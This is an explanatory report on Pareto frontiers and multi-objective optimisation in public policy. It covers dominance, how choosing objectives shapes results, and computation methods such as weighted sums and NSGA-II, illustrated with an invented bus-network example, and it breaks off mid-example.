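# Trade-off frontiers in public policy: choosing among Pareto-optimal policies when objectives conflict

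## What a trade-off frontier is

A trade-off frontier is the set of best available results when a choice must serve several conflicting aims. At any point on the frontier, you can improve the result on one aim only by accepting a worse result on another. Economists, engineers and operations researchers (who apply mathematics to practical decisions) find such frontiers by multi-objective optimisation, a search that keeps two or more measures of success separate instead of combining them into one. Many of them call the frontier the Pareto front, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923).

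Public policy is full of choices like this. Tserpes (2015), in *CONSENSUS Project*, gives two examples: a biofuel policy, which affects food prices as well as fuel supply, and a rise in value-added tax, which is meant to raise revenue but may reduce it by causing a recession. Papalexopoulos (2022), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, a doctoral thesis that grew partly out of work on the US rules for allocating donor lungs, adds that stakeholders often disagree about how to balance a policy's aims, and that many of them have no technical training. Papalexopoulos wants to show them the range of achievable outcomes so that they can debate those.

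In this report, a policy is a complete course of action that a public body could adopt, such as a whole timetable or a whole set of allocation rules. An objective is a measured quantity that the decision-maker wants to increase or decrease. The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to choose a policy, while the analyst works out the options.

### Seven bus networks

In an invented example, a town is redesigning its bus network on a fixed budget. Its council wants to increase both the number of people who board a bus each day and the percentage of residents who live near a stop. These objectives conflict because running a bus every few minutes along a busy corridor attracts more riders, while sending the same bus around the outlying estates serves more homes but carries fewer people. The planners are considering six new plans as well as the present network, F.

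| Plan | Daily boardings (thousands) | Residents near a stop (%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | undominated |
| B | 92 | 64 | undominated |
| C | 78 | 70 | undominated |
| D | 70 | 84 | undominated |
| E | 50 | 90 | undominated |
| F (present network) | 85 | 60 | dominated by B |
| G | 68 | 80 | dominated by D |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates F because, for the same money, it brings 7,000 more boardings a day and puts another 4 per cent of residents near a stop. D dominates G by 2,000 boardings a day and 4 percentage points of coverage. Nothing dominates the other five plans. From A to E in the table, boardings fall and coverage rises at every step, so between any two of these plans, each is better on one objective and worse on the other. F doesn't dominate any of them because it has fewer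 boardings than A and less coverage than B, C, D and E. G doesn't either, because it has fewer boardings than A, B, C and D and less coverage than E. These five plans are the Pareto-optimal policies, and their pairs of scores make up the frontier.

The clause about being better on "at least one" objective allows for ties. In Tserpes's table of four policy alternatives scored on three objectives, the second scores 5, 6 and 9 and the fourth scores 5, 4 and 1. They tie on the first objective, but the second dominates the fourth because it scores better on the other two.

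A Pareto-optimal policy can be a worse choice than a dominated one, depending on how much weight each objective gets. Tserpes at one point describes Pareto-optimal solutions as superior to any other in the set, which is too strong. Among the bus plans, E is undominated and F, the present network, is dominated, but E does not dominate F. A council that cared mostly about ridership would sensibly prefer F, with 85,000 boardings, to E, with 50,000. But if it cared only about these two objectives, it could not sensibly keep F when B was available.

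The frontier also depends on which policies are available. If a planner designed a network that scored 95 and 85 on the same budget, it would dominate B, C and D, leaving only A, E and the new network on the frontier. When the list of candidates omits better policies, the frontier omits them too, and readers can't tell this from its shape.

### Policies and their results

In symbols, let X be the set of available policies and suppose there are p objectives, each written so that more is better (one that the town wants low, such as cost, goes in with a minus sign). Let fₖ(x) be the score of policy x on objective k, and let f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₚ(x)) be its full list of scores. Then policy x′ dominates policy x when

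fₖ(x′) ≥ fₖ(x) for every k, and fₖ(x′) > fₖ(x) for at least one k.

A policy x is Pareto-optimal when no x′ in X dominates it. The frontier is the set {f(x) : x in P}, where P is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. In the bus example, X has seven members, p is 2, and f(B) is (92, 64). P contains A, B, C, D and E, so the frontier is five points on a chart of coverage against boardings.

The definition gives only a partial ordering of policies, because one policy can score higher on one objective and lower on another. This is why a frontier usually has more than one point. With a single objective, any two scores can be put in order, so the frontier is just the highest attainable score.

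P is a set of policies that a council can adopt, whereas the frontier is a set of results, which the council can't guarantee. *PFTuner* (2026), a paper on tuning the settings of software systems, makes the usual distinction between the Pareto-optimal set and the Pareto front, which is the image of that set in the space of objectives. Many writers use the terms more loosely. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, lists five terms for the same idea (efficient, noninferior, nondominated, admissible and Pareto optimal) and observes that authors apply them sometimes to decisions and sometimes to outcomes.

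The distinction matters in practice because two policies can have the same result. Two quite different route maps might both score 92 and 64, and so appear as one dot on the chart, even though one serves the hospital district and the other serves the housing by the river. The residents by the river would see them as different policies. If the council agrees that the difference matters, it has to add it as another objective or decide on it separately.

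### From persons to objectives

The idea began with bargaining. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe and Friday negotiating how much labour Friday will give and what wage Crusoe will pay. Under most possible contracts, both men could gain by changing the terms. Edgeworth used the name "contract curve" for the line of contracts where any small change that raises one man's utility lowers the other's. One way he found the curve was to hold one man's utility constant and maximise the other's, which is close to how analysts often compute frontiers today. Edgeworth also saw that the curve does not determine which contract the two will choose, because their agreement supplies only one condition for two unknowns, the labour and the wage. He looked to competition or ethical motives to fix the terms.

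Pareto gave the idea its general form in his *Manuale di Economia Politica* of 1906. He wrote that members of a community enjoy maximum "ophelimity" (his word for satisfaction) when every small move away from their position pleases some of them and displeases others. Ehrgott traces the modern term to this passage and finds the phrase Pareto "optimum" first in a 1950 book by the economist I. M. D. Little, in a discussion of income distribution.

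Two things changed around 1951. The comparison was no longer between persons, and it no longer stopped at small steps. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, studied an economy, or any part of one, that turns some goods into others by means of "activities", each with fixed proportions of inputs and outputs. An attainable set of goods flows is efficient, in Koopmans's definition, if no other attainable set has flows at least as large throughout and one that is actually larger. With "policy" in place of activity levels and "objective" in place of goods, this is the definition of an undominated policy given above. Koopmans kept the activities apart from the flows they give rise to, though he was willing to call both of them efficient. (Ehrgott, quoting a longer chapter that Koopmans published in the same year, has him using the word of outcomes only.)

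Koopmans had public bodies partly in mind. Two of his contemporaries, Marshall Wood and George Dantzig, were working out how the United States Air Force should allocate goods and services internally, without market prices, and they expected the new electronic computers to make central calculation feasible. Koopmans's own example was the routing of empty railway cars, which have no market price that differs from place to place. He also deliberately set distribution aside. He argued that one can study what efficient production makes possible without first deciding who ought to get the goods, just as one can when studying a demand curve.

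Koopmans's model assumes that any activity can run at any level, which is not true of most policies. In the model, producers can therefore mix two techniques in any proportion, and the efficient points form a connected surface made of flat pieces. A town cannot run 40 per cent of plan A and 60 per cent of plan B, so the bus frontier is five separate points, and a line drawn through them passes through results that no available plan delivers.

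In *Nonlinear Programming*, Kuhn and Tucker (1951) completed the move to a general mathematical problem by applying efficiency, a notion they credited to Koopmans, to any list of functions g₁(x), …, gₚ(x), whatever these measure. Their "vector maximum problem" is to find an x that satisfies the constraints and that no other permitted x dominates. They also proved that, when the functions are concave (roughly, when returns diminish), suitable positive weights on the objectives turn the problem into the maximisation of a single sum. The weighted-sum method developed from this result.

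Kuhn and Tucker also noticed, with thanks to C. B. Tompkins, that an undominated point can be one hardly anyone would choose. Suppose one objective is x and the other is 2x − x², where x can be any number from zero upwards. Raising x improves both objectives until x reaches 1. After that the first keeps rising and the second falls, so every x from 1 upwards is undominated. But at x = 1, a step of 0.01 gains 0.01 on the first objective and loses only 0.0001 on the second, and smaller steps gain even more for each unit lost. Kuhn and Tucker set such points aside as not "proper", and Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, tightened the rule. For a point to be proper, there must be a finite ceiling such that any gain on one objective, divided by the loss on at least one other, stays at or below it. The problem cannot arise with a finite list like the bus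 plans, because every such ratio is finite and the largest can serve as the ceiling.

Mathematicians were late to use Pareto's name. The earliest uses Ehrgott found in their journals are from 1970, although Geoffrion's memorandum for the RAND Corporation and the Air Force already lists "Pareto optimality" as another term for efficiency. By then, planners of public works had adopted the idea, notably in the Harvard Water Program's studies of river basins. This history has made the vocabulary confusing. Economists who call a change a Pareto improvement usually mean that no person loses by it. B dominates F on boardings and coverage, but some residents may still lose the stop outside their house, so replacing F with B may not be a Pareto improvement in the economists' sense.

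### Preferences before, after or during the search

Choosing among the five remaining plans requires a preference between boardings and coverage. Researchers still classify their methods by when the decision-maker supplies that preference. Hwang, Paidy and colleagues (1980), in *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives*, sorted about two dozen methods by whether the preference comes before the search, progressively during it, afterwards, or not at all. *An Overview of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs* (1984) is organised around the same three moments.

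If the council states its preference before the analysis, it decides how many boardings a percentage point of coverage is worth, the analyst combines both objectives into one score, and the computer returns one plan. This is quick, but the council has to choose the number when it knows least about how that number will affect the result. The best plan is B at 1,000 boardings per point but D, a very different network, at 1,200, with the switch at 1,100. A council that has not seen the options cannot know that a small change in its number would change the plan.

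If the council states its preference only after the analysis, the analyst computes the frontier and the council chooses from it. But a real network with a handful of objectives may have thousands of undominated plans, too many for a committee to read. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) therefore treats "pruning", or selecting a small subset that still represents the whole, as a separate category of method.

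Interactive methods collect the decision-maker's preferences during the search, over several rounds. For example, the analyst shows the council plan B. The council replies that 64 per cent coverage is too low and that it would let boardings fall as far as 70,000 to improve it. The next search, under that limit, produces plan D. STEM, an early method from 1971, works in roughly this way, with the decision-maker seeing a compromise and choosing which objective to relax. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for this kind of exchange, recommends interactive methods when the decision-maker does not fully know their preferences beforehand, when the undominated set is too large to inspect, or when people learn what is feasible as they go. It also notes, as a weakness, that these methods assume the decision-maker can give stable answers in whatever form the method requires.

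Computing the frontier before choosing a policy may appeal more to a public body than to a private firm. The analyst can start before people agree on what matters, and people who disagree can all look at the same frontier.

### Why the computation can come first

This is possible because dominance depends only on which direction is better for each objective. Suppose a council member ranks results by a private score u, and the analyst knows only that u goes up whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. If x′ dominates x, then u(f(x′)) is greater than u(f(x)), so x cannot be that member's favourite. This holds for every such u, whether the member strongly favours ridership or coverage, or has a complicated view with thresholds. The analyst can therefore strike out F and G without asking members about their preferences.

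The analyst cannot narrow the list further, because each remaining plan would be the best choice under some reasonable preference. A council that insisted on at least 75,000 boardings and at least 70 per cent coverage would have to choose C, the only plan that meets both demands, even though C looks the least attractive of the five because it is much worse than B on boardings and than D on coverage. An analyst who deleted C in advance would be making the council's decision for it. Geoffrion had this division of labour in mind when he wrote that analysis by trade-off curves preserves the conflict between criteria that have no common measure, and so permits "the proper blending of human judgment and mathematical analysis". Tserpes puts the division more bluntly, writing that the model reduces policy-making to a strictly mathematical problem and that the choice among the optimal points is entirely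 up to the policy-maker.

That independence from preferences holds only once the objectives are fixed, and choosing them itself expresses a preference. Suppose the council also cares how many existing passengers would have to change their route. F, the present network, scores perfectly on this objective because nobody would have to change, so B would no longer dominate it. F would return to the list even though its boardings and coverage stayed the same.

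So the order of the work matters. First, the decision-maker, or whoever has the standing, chooses the objectives. The analyst then computes the frontier and checks how far to trust it, because the 92,000 boardings under plan B are a forecast and the search may have missed better plans. The council can then read the frontier, mostly by working out how much of one objective it would give up for the other with each move along it, and choose a policy. In practice people return to earlier steps, most often when seeing the options reminds someone of an objective nobody had thought to measure, and the analyst then has to compute the frontier again.

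## Deciding what to measure and for whom

When a council chooses its objectives, it decides much of the outcome before anyone computes a frontier. A policy that scores higher than every other policy on some objective is undominated. Adding an objective can therefore often keep a favourite policy under consideration, and removing one may eliminate a rival's favourite. In *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs call measuring welfare "itself a policy", because whoever does it must choose what to measure and how.

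The council first picks which effects count. Then somebody writes a formula for each effect, chooses the years and people it covers, and decides whether to treat the result as something to improve or as a limit that every policy must meet. These later decisions can change the recommended policy as much as the choice of effects does, even though they may look technical enough to leave to the analyst.

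### Which effects count

Cost is easy to leave out of the objectives when a budget is already set. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (van de Poll, 2026) models a college that wants less teacher absence, more completed diplomas and better exit results. The college can change six working practices, such as how it records attendance or how quickly it answers requests for computer help, and 389 combinations fit within its €50,000 budget. The effects are invented. In the model's most favourable case, one plan costs €49,000, cuts absence from 8 to 4.95 per cent, raises completion from 65 to 75.25 per cent and raises an index of exit results from 0.70 to 0.8125. A second plan costs €38,000 and makes the same changes, except to attendance records and the follow-up of absences. By van de Poll's equations, it would bring absence to 5.6 per cent, completion to 69.5 per cent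 and the index to 0.81.

If the three educational outcomes are the only objectives, the more expensive plan dominates the cheaper one, so the college's managers would never see the cheaper one. If cost is also an objective, the cheaper plan is undominated, because no other plan at €38,000 or less does as well on the exit index. Managers with a good use for the €11,000 it saves might choose it. The budget doesn't prevent the mistake of leaving cost out, because both plans fit within it. As van de Poll points out, a limit on spending serves a different purpose from a preference for spending less.

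### Four formulations of one reservoir problem

People who agree on the effects of policies can still arrive at very different policies if they measure those effects with different formulas. A clear demonstration comes from the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs stand upstream of Hanoi. Full reservoirs generate more electricity, but emptier ones leave room to catch a monsoon flood, and farmers need water in the dry season. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) computed a frontier for each of four ways of measuring these three aims.

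The first formulation was meant to be the cautious one, because Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative operating rules, especially for floods. The researchers simulated each policy over 50 different 20-year sequences of river flow, averaged its results within each sequence, and scored it by the worst of the 50 averages. For floods, they used a damage curve suggested by the national flood committee. The curve rises gently while the water level at Hanoi is between 6 and 11.25 metres, and very steeply above that, because the dikes are 13.4 metres high.

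For the second formulation, they simulated 1,000 separate years and scored each policy on a year so bad that only 1 per cent of years are worse. They also replaced the damage curve with two simpler measures, the highest water level of the year and how long the river stays above 6 metres once it gets there. The third formulation used averages for everything except the highest water level. The fourth added to the third an objective to reduce the variation in hydropower from year to year.

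The policies from the "worst case" formulation turned out to risk serious floods. They kept the reservoirs fullest and did well on hydropower under every formulation's measure, but several would have let a once-in-a-century flood over the dikes. This was largely because the flood scores were averaged over 20 years, which could hide one disastrous year among many dry ones and give a policy with frequent small floods the same score as one with a rare catastrophe. The steep damage curve also made the scores erratic. When Quinn and colleagues tested the same policies on 100 times as many simulated sequences, the flood scores got worse, and some policies that had looked poor overtook others that had looked good. The second formulation did yield policies that held back the once-in-a-century flood, though they generated somewhat less electricity.

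Splitting the flood objective in two also revealed a conflict that the single damage score had hidden. To lower the highest peak, operators have to release water early, which keeps the river at Hanoi moderately high for much of the monsoon and puts pressure on the dikes for longer. The fourth formulation was flawed in a different way, because its measure of variation penalises unusually good years as well as bad ones. Its steadiest policies generated only about as much power on average as the second formulation's policies did in their bad years.

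Protection against a once-in-a-century flood, the test that the first set of policies failed, was the researchers' own assumption about what people in Hanoi would want. The exact threshold is therefore open to dispute, but the ministry wanted a worst-case formulation because it was cautious about floods, and the formula failed by that standard. The study covers one river and simulates its flows under an unchanging climate, so it can't show how often sensible-looking formulas fail. It does show that a committee could pick a reasonable compromise from the first frontier without being able to see that the whole frontier favoured hydropower.

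### Over what period

Policies often outlast the politicians who adopt them, and some change the population they act on. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender that wants to avoid losses and treat two groups of applicants fairly. They combine the two aims into one objective, with a weight between 0 and 1 on fairness and the remainder on the lender's loss, and find the best policy for each of 200 weights. All these policies are undominated for today's applicants. But repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and the lender meets the same people again later.

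The researchers simulated one round of this with American credit data, assuming that repayment adds 75 points, default subtracts 150 and refusal subtracts 50. They measured unfairness by the refusal rate of whichever group fared worse. Every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19 was dominated, because some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The cut-off rose to 0.27 if repayment added 150 points, and fell to 0.09 if it added only 37.5. A trade-off that appears in one year may therefore disappear over a longer period.

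But this depended on the measure of fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead used the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, the lender's later loss was lowest when fairness had no weight. The best policies closed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, who make up 88 per cent of the sample. The score these applicants needed rose from around 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. The result also depends on assumed changes in credit scores over a single round. A longer period captures more of a policy's effects but relies more on forecasts.

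### Groups and persons

Lending also shows how much depends on whose results the analyst measures. Researchers who study automated decisions usually judge fairness by the predictions, for instance by whether creditworthy applicants from each group are equally likely to get a loan. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared this with measuring how the decisions affect people. Using German credit data, they first found the policies that were undominated on accuracy and equal treatment of creditworthy applicants. When they scored these policies on the lender's expected profit and the applicants' welfare, the results covered only a narrow range of profit and welfare, and many of the policies were dominated by ones the first search had left out.

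The welfare figures are assumptions about how much a loan or a refusal matters to an applicant, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim they are the right ones. Anyone who measures only predictions also makes an assumption about welfare, though a less visible one. Their second comparison is more striking because it measures welfare throughout and changes only the definition of fairness. The lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit if fairness meant raising the welfare of the worst-off group, but less than 75 per cent if it meant removing the welfare gap between groups. Both figures are for policies that set a separate threshold for each group.

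Gaps and totals describe a whole population, so a policy can improve both while making some people worse off. Suppose a town has two residents and the council can measure their welfare on a common scale.

| Welfare of the two residents | Total | Gap | Worse-off resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| (7, 6) | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| (10, 12) | 22 | 2 | 10 |

Dominance over objectives does not imply dominance over persons, or vice versa. If the council's objectives are a higher total and a smaller gap between the two residents, (7, 6) dominates (10, 2), although the first resident loses 3. Moving from (10, 10) to (10, 12) is a Pareto improvement because it helps one resident and harms nobody, but (10, 12) does not dominate (10, 10) on the council's objectives because its gap is larger.

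The council can avoid the second of these results by replacing the gap with the welfare of the worse-off resident. That is 10 in both cases, so (10, 12) dominates because its total is higher. Every Pareto improvement over persons will count as dominance if the objectives follow one rule: whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, at least one objective rises and none falls. Measures of inequality can break this rule. Whether they should is a moral question, because someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to keep (10, 10) on the list, while someone who cares only about how well people live does not.

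The case of the resident who drops from 10 to 7 is harder to fix. To ensure that a policy never dominates another while leaving someone worse off, the council would in effect have to treat each resident's welfare as a separate objective. Fayard and colleagues call this kind of comparison "very unrealistic" for designing public policies, because these typically benefit some people at the expense of others. With thousands of residents, and so thousands of objectives, almost every policy would be undominated.

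### What each added objective does

The same thing happens more slowly with ordinary objectives. Adding one can't make an undominated policy dominated, unless another policy ties with it on all the old objectives, but it can easily make dominated policies undominated. If 100 policies have random scores that are independent across objectives, on average about 5 of them are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five.

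These numbers come from a recursion that Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2004), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, use to estimate the work a database must do to find undominated records. Write E(n, p) for the expected number of undominated policies among n policies with p objectives, and assume there are no ties. Then

E(n, 1) = 1, and E(n, p) = E(1, p−1)/1 + E(2, p−1)/2 + … + E(n, p−1)/n.

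We can derive the formula by ranking the policies from best to worst on the last objective. The i-th policy can't be dominated by any policy below it. The i − 1 policies above it already beat it on that objective, so it is undominated only if none of them dominates it on the other p − 1. Among these i policies, E(i, p−1) are expected to be undominated on the other objectives, and each of the i is equally likely to be one of them, so the i-th policy's chance of being undominated overall is E(i, p−1)/i. Adding up these chances for all the policies gives the formula. With two objectives, the top policy is certain to be undominated, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and for 100 policies the sum is 5.19.

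Real objectives are seldom independent. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) proves that with two or more objectives, the expected number of undominated policies among n can be anything from 1 to n, depending on how the scores are related. It is 1 when all the objectives rank the policies in the same order and n when they conflict completely, as when every policy's scores add up to the same total. Independent objectives fall in between. Partial conflict can also raise the number. If two scores are spread evenly over all the positive pairs whose sum stays under a cap, about 17 policies in 100 are undominated, compared with about 5 when the scores are independent.

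As a rule of thumb, the list of undominated policies is shorter when objectives rise and fall together, and longer when one tends to rise as another falls. Fill and Sun prove this only for their own definitions of positive and negative dependence, and ordinary correlation is a cruder measure. The college fits the pattern. With cost included, it has four objectives, and between 127 and 149 of its 389 affordable plans are undominated, depending on the case, compared with about 52 if the scores were independent. The number is probably higher because nearly every improvement costs money.

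A council can keep the list shorter by reporting some results without optimising them. Quinn and colleagues recommend this for economic estimates, which they left out of the search and suggested adding afterwards to help people compare the policies it had found. The risk, which the college also took with cost, is that the search may discard a policy that does well on the reported result before anyone sees it.

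### Objectives and limits

Another way to shorten the list is to turn an objective into a limit that every policy must meet. The council in the bus example might require that at least 65 per cent of residents live near a stop, and then maximise boardings. It would choose plan C, with 78,000 boardings a day. If it had required 64 per cent, it would have chosen plan B, with 92,000. Raising the requirement by one percentage point therefore reduces daily boardings by 14,000, but a council that sees only the winning plan won't know this.

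A limit amounts to a strong preference, because it implies that no gain elsewhere, however large, could make up for falling slightly short of it, and that exceeding it has no value. Some concerns are like this, such as a legal right or the height of a dike, but many others become limits because somebody needed a number. Before accepting a limit, a decision-maker can ask whether they would want to consider a policy that narrowly missed it but was far better in every other way. If so, the concern should be an objective.

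The same quantity can also be both a constraint and an objective. In three of their four formulations, Quinn and colleagues required the once-in-a-century flood to stay below the top of the dikes and also counted a lower flood as better. This suits cases where crossing a threshold is disastrous but staying further from it is still safer.

Even when the council can't change a limit, computing the frontier with and without it can be useful, because the comparison shows the people who could change it how much it worsens the trade-off. A law might, for instance, forbid a lender to set different thresholds for different groups. In Gupta and colleagues' example, a lender with one shared threshold could not bring the gap in welfare near zero without losing substantial profit, while one with separate thresholds came much closer.

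### Testing the list

Double counting distorts a single weighted score more than it distorts a frontier. If the council lists both boardings and fare income, and every passenger pays the same fare, the two measures rank the plans identically, so listing both doesn't change which plans dominate which. But if somebody adds the objectives into a single score, ridership is weighted twice. An analyst can catch this by holding one measure fixed and asking whether anybody would still care about the other. Sometimes the records don't show whether two measures overlap. The college's cost sheet gives euros and staff hours for each change but doesn't make clear whether the euros already pay for the hours, so van de Poll reports the hours separately and doesn't add a wage bill.

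Proxies need closer checking, because a search over thousands of policies tends to find ones that raise the score without serving the aim. A college can raise its completion rate by making its assessments easier, as van de Poll notes. Valdrighi and colleagues found a less obvious case when they simulated a lender that judges itself by accuracy, so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error. They assumed that a default lowered a credit score by 150 points and that nothing raised it. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay. Many defaulted and their scores dropped, so the lender could then refuse them and have the refusals count as correct. Its accuracy improved while the applicants became less creditworthy. The lender never gained from this when the measure was based on profit from the loans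 it made. It helps to describe, before the search, the easiest way to improve each score while making things worse, and then to check whether the top-scoring policies do anything similar.

Averages can hide differences between groups. On the questionnaire that the college used, the possible scores for each practice are 0, 5 and 10. A staff team's average of 5 may mean that everyone is in the middle or that half the team is at each extreme, and those two teams need different help. Likewise, plan D's 84 per cent coverage might leave out scattered houses or one entire estate. The council can check by splitting the measure by district, income or any other division that concerns people, and seeing whether the plans' ranking changes. If it does, the council could make the worst-served group's result an objective, which adds one measure instead of one for each group.

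### Who should approve the list

The decision-maker should approve the list, because choosing objectives is part of the decision. People whom the policy will affect should first be able to propose objectives, since they are most likely to know what is missing. Fayard and colleagues require advice on public decisions to be legitimate, meaningful to the analyst and useful to the client. A frontier would not be legitimate if nobody with standing had accepted its objectives, however well the analyst had computed it.

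Approval in advance is not enough, though. On the Red River, the agriculture ministry had accepted the formula for water shortages and the flood committee had suggested the damage curve, but the resulting policies still neglected the floods that worried them most, which would have been hard to foresee from the formulas. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies*, recommend optimising under several formulations and displaying the results. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* likewise favours learning across rival framings when people dispute what the problem is. It would therefore make sense for a council to approve its list provisionally before the computation and give final approval after seeing what kinds of policy the list produces.

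The second approval gives people a chance to manipulate the process, because someone whose favourite plan has just been dominated can look for an objective on which it does well. The new objective may still be a good one. In the bus example, counting the passengers who would have to change their route brought the present network back onto the list, and those passengers have a real complaint, whoever raises it. When members can't agree on whether an objective belongs, including it is usually safer, because leaving it out may remove policies that some of them would have chosen, while including it mostly makes the list longer. The council can then publish the frontier with and without the disputed objective, along with any concerns that nobody could measure.

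## Computing the frontier

An analyst can find the frontier among seven bus plans by comparing every pair, but most real problems have too many policies for that. A town that can run each of 40 bus routes at any of five frequencies has about 9 × 10²⁷ possible timetables, and a computer can simulate only a tiny fraction of them. Analysts need ways to find undominated policies without evaluating every possible policy. Older methods solve a series of problems with one objective each. Newer ones improve a population of policies together, or train a program to make the decisions.

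### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to give each objective a weight, add the weighted objectives into one score and find the policy with the highest score. The analyst then repeats the search with different weights and collects the winners. For the bus plans, let w be the weight on boardings, counted in thousands, and 1 − w the weight on coverage. When w is 0.5, B scores 78, D 77, A 75, C 74 and E 70, so B wins. A has 8,000 more boardings than B but 14 percentage points less coverage, so it scores higher than B when 8w > 14(1 − w), or w > 0.636. By the same calculation, B wins from 0.476 to 0.636, D from 0.231 to 0.476, and E below that.

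Any plan that scores highest with positive weights on both objectives is undominated, because a plan that dominated it would have scored higher. C is also undominated, but it never scores highest at any weight, because it beats B only when w is below 0.3 and beats D only when w is above 0.636.

A chart with boardings on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis shows why. Results with equal scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The plan with the highest score is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards. At C's 78,000 boardings, the line from B to D is at 76.7 per cent coverage, but C has only 70 per cent. Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore reaches C before it reaches at least one of B and D. Researchers call the points that weighted sums can find "supported", and C is unsupported because it lies in a dent in the frontier. *Harmony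 Harness* (2026), a paper on tuning the software around AI agents, uses the term in making the same point about weighted sums.

Dents also occur when policies vary smoothly. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, consider the problem of enclosing a large rectangle with little fencing. Every square is undominated, because no other rectangle encloses as much with the same length of fence. Suppose the score is half the area minus half the length of the fence. Setting the derivative to zero gives the square with sides of 2, which scores −2, the lowest of any square. A square with sides of 10 scores 30, and no enclosure scores 0. Doubling the fence quadruples the area, so with any positive weights the highest score goes to either the largest square available or no enclosure. Public projects with increasing returns, such as a railway that carries hardly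 anyone until its last section opens, can have frontiers of the same shape.

Missing C would do no harm if the council could mix its plans. By running B and D in alternate years, it would average 81,000 boardings and 74 per cent coverage, both higher than C's. But passengers could hardly rely on a network that changed every year, and for some policies a good average is not enough. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of a hydroelectric plant, whose managers would not want a policy that might drain the reservoir and devastate nearby towns, even if it was optimal on average.

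Weighted sums work well when the frontier has no dents. This is true of linear programmes, in which every objective and limit is a sum of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers, and the quantities can be fractional. For other problems, weighted sums give a quick first look, but evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced results. For the bus plans, using eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives A four times, E three times, and B and D twice each.

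### The constraint method

An analyst can find C by setting a minimum for coverage, such as the council's 65 per cent (68 would give the same result). The constraint method does this systematically, optimising one objective while holding the others at or above chosen minimums. To find the whole frontier, the analyst first maximises boardings with no minimum coverage and gets A. The analyst then requires more coverage than A provides, gets B, and continues in this way until no plan qualifies. Six searches find all five plans and show that there are no others.

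| Plan | Weight on boardings at which it wins | Minimum coverage at which it wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.636 | up to 50 |
| B | 0.476 to 0.636 | above 50, up to 64 |
| C | none | above 64, up to 70 |
| D | 0.231 to 0.476 | above 70, up to 84 |
| E | below 0.231 | above 84, up to 90 |

If another plan had 78,000 boardings and 69 per cent coverage, it would tie with C under a 68 per cent minimum, and the computer might return that plan even though C dominates it. A second search for the highest coverage among plans with 78,000 boardings prevents this.

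The larger difficulty is the number of searches, because the analyst has to try every combination of minimums. With 20 levels for each minimum, two objectives need 20 searches, three need 400 and five need 160,000. Emmerich and Deutz add that the analyst must first know the range of each objective along the frontier, and that the worst value in that range is hard to compute. The method therefore works best with two or three objectives and a solver that can guarantee the best answer under each set of minimums.

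Weights can also select C if the analyst applies them to shortfalls. The Chebyshev score measures how far each plan falls short of the best value available on each objective (100 for boardings and 90 for coverage), multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest result. The plan with the lowest score wins. C falls short by 22 and 20, B by 8 and 26, and D by 30 and 6. With equal weights, C wins with 22, against 26 for B and 30 for D. On a chart, the line joining results with equal Chebyshev scores has a sharp corner. As *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains, a corner like this can touch parts of a frontier that a straight line can't. With suitable weights, the Chebyshev score can find every point on the frontier. It has the same problem with ties, which analysts usually solve by adding a very small weighted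 sum to the score.

### Evolutionary search

All these methods assume that the analyst can find the best policy for a given score. Often there is only a simulator, which takes in a bus network and returns its results but gives no hint of how to improve it. Evolutionary algorithms are designed for this situation. They make random changes to a population of policies and keep the better ones. The most widely cited for problems with several objectives is NSGA-II, a "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm" that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. With a population of 100 bus networks, it works like this:

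1. The algorithm creates 100 random networks and simulates each one.
2. It selects pairs of parents. For each parent, it draws two networks at random and keeps the better-ranked one.
3. It combines each pair, for instance by taking some routes from one parent and the rest from the other, and then makes a few random changes. It continues until it has simulated 100 new networks.
4. It pools the old and new networks and sorts them into layers. The undominated networks form the first layer. After setting these aside, it puts the networks that are undominated among the rest into the second layer, and so on.
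5. It fills the next population from the first layer downwards. If a layer is too big for the remaining places, it keeps the networks whose results have the most space around them.

It then returns to the second step, and stops when the results no longer improve or the computing budget runs out.

To illustrate the last two steps, suppose the pool consists of the seven bus plans and NSGA-II can keep only four. The first layer contains A, B, C, D and E, which is one too many. The algorithm always keeps the plans at the ends, A and E. For each of the others, it calculates a "crowding distance" by taking the gap between the plan's two neighbours on each objective and averaging these gaps. D's neighbours, C and E, are 28 apart on boardings and 20 apart on coverage, so its distance is 24. B and C tie at 21, so the algorithm drops one of them at random.

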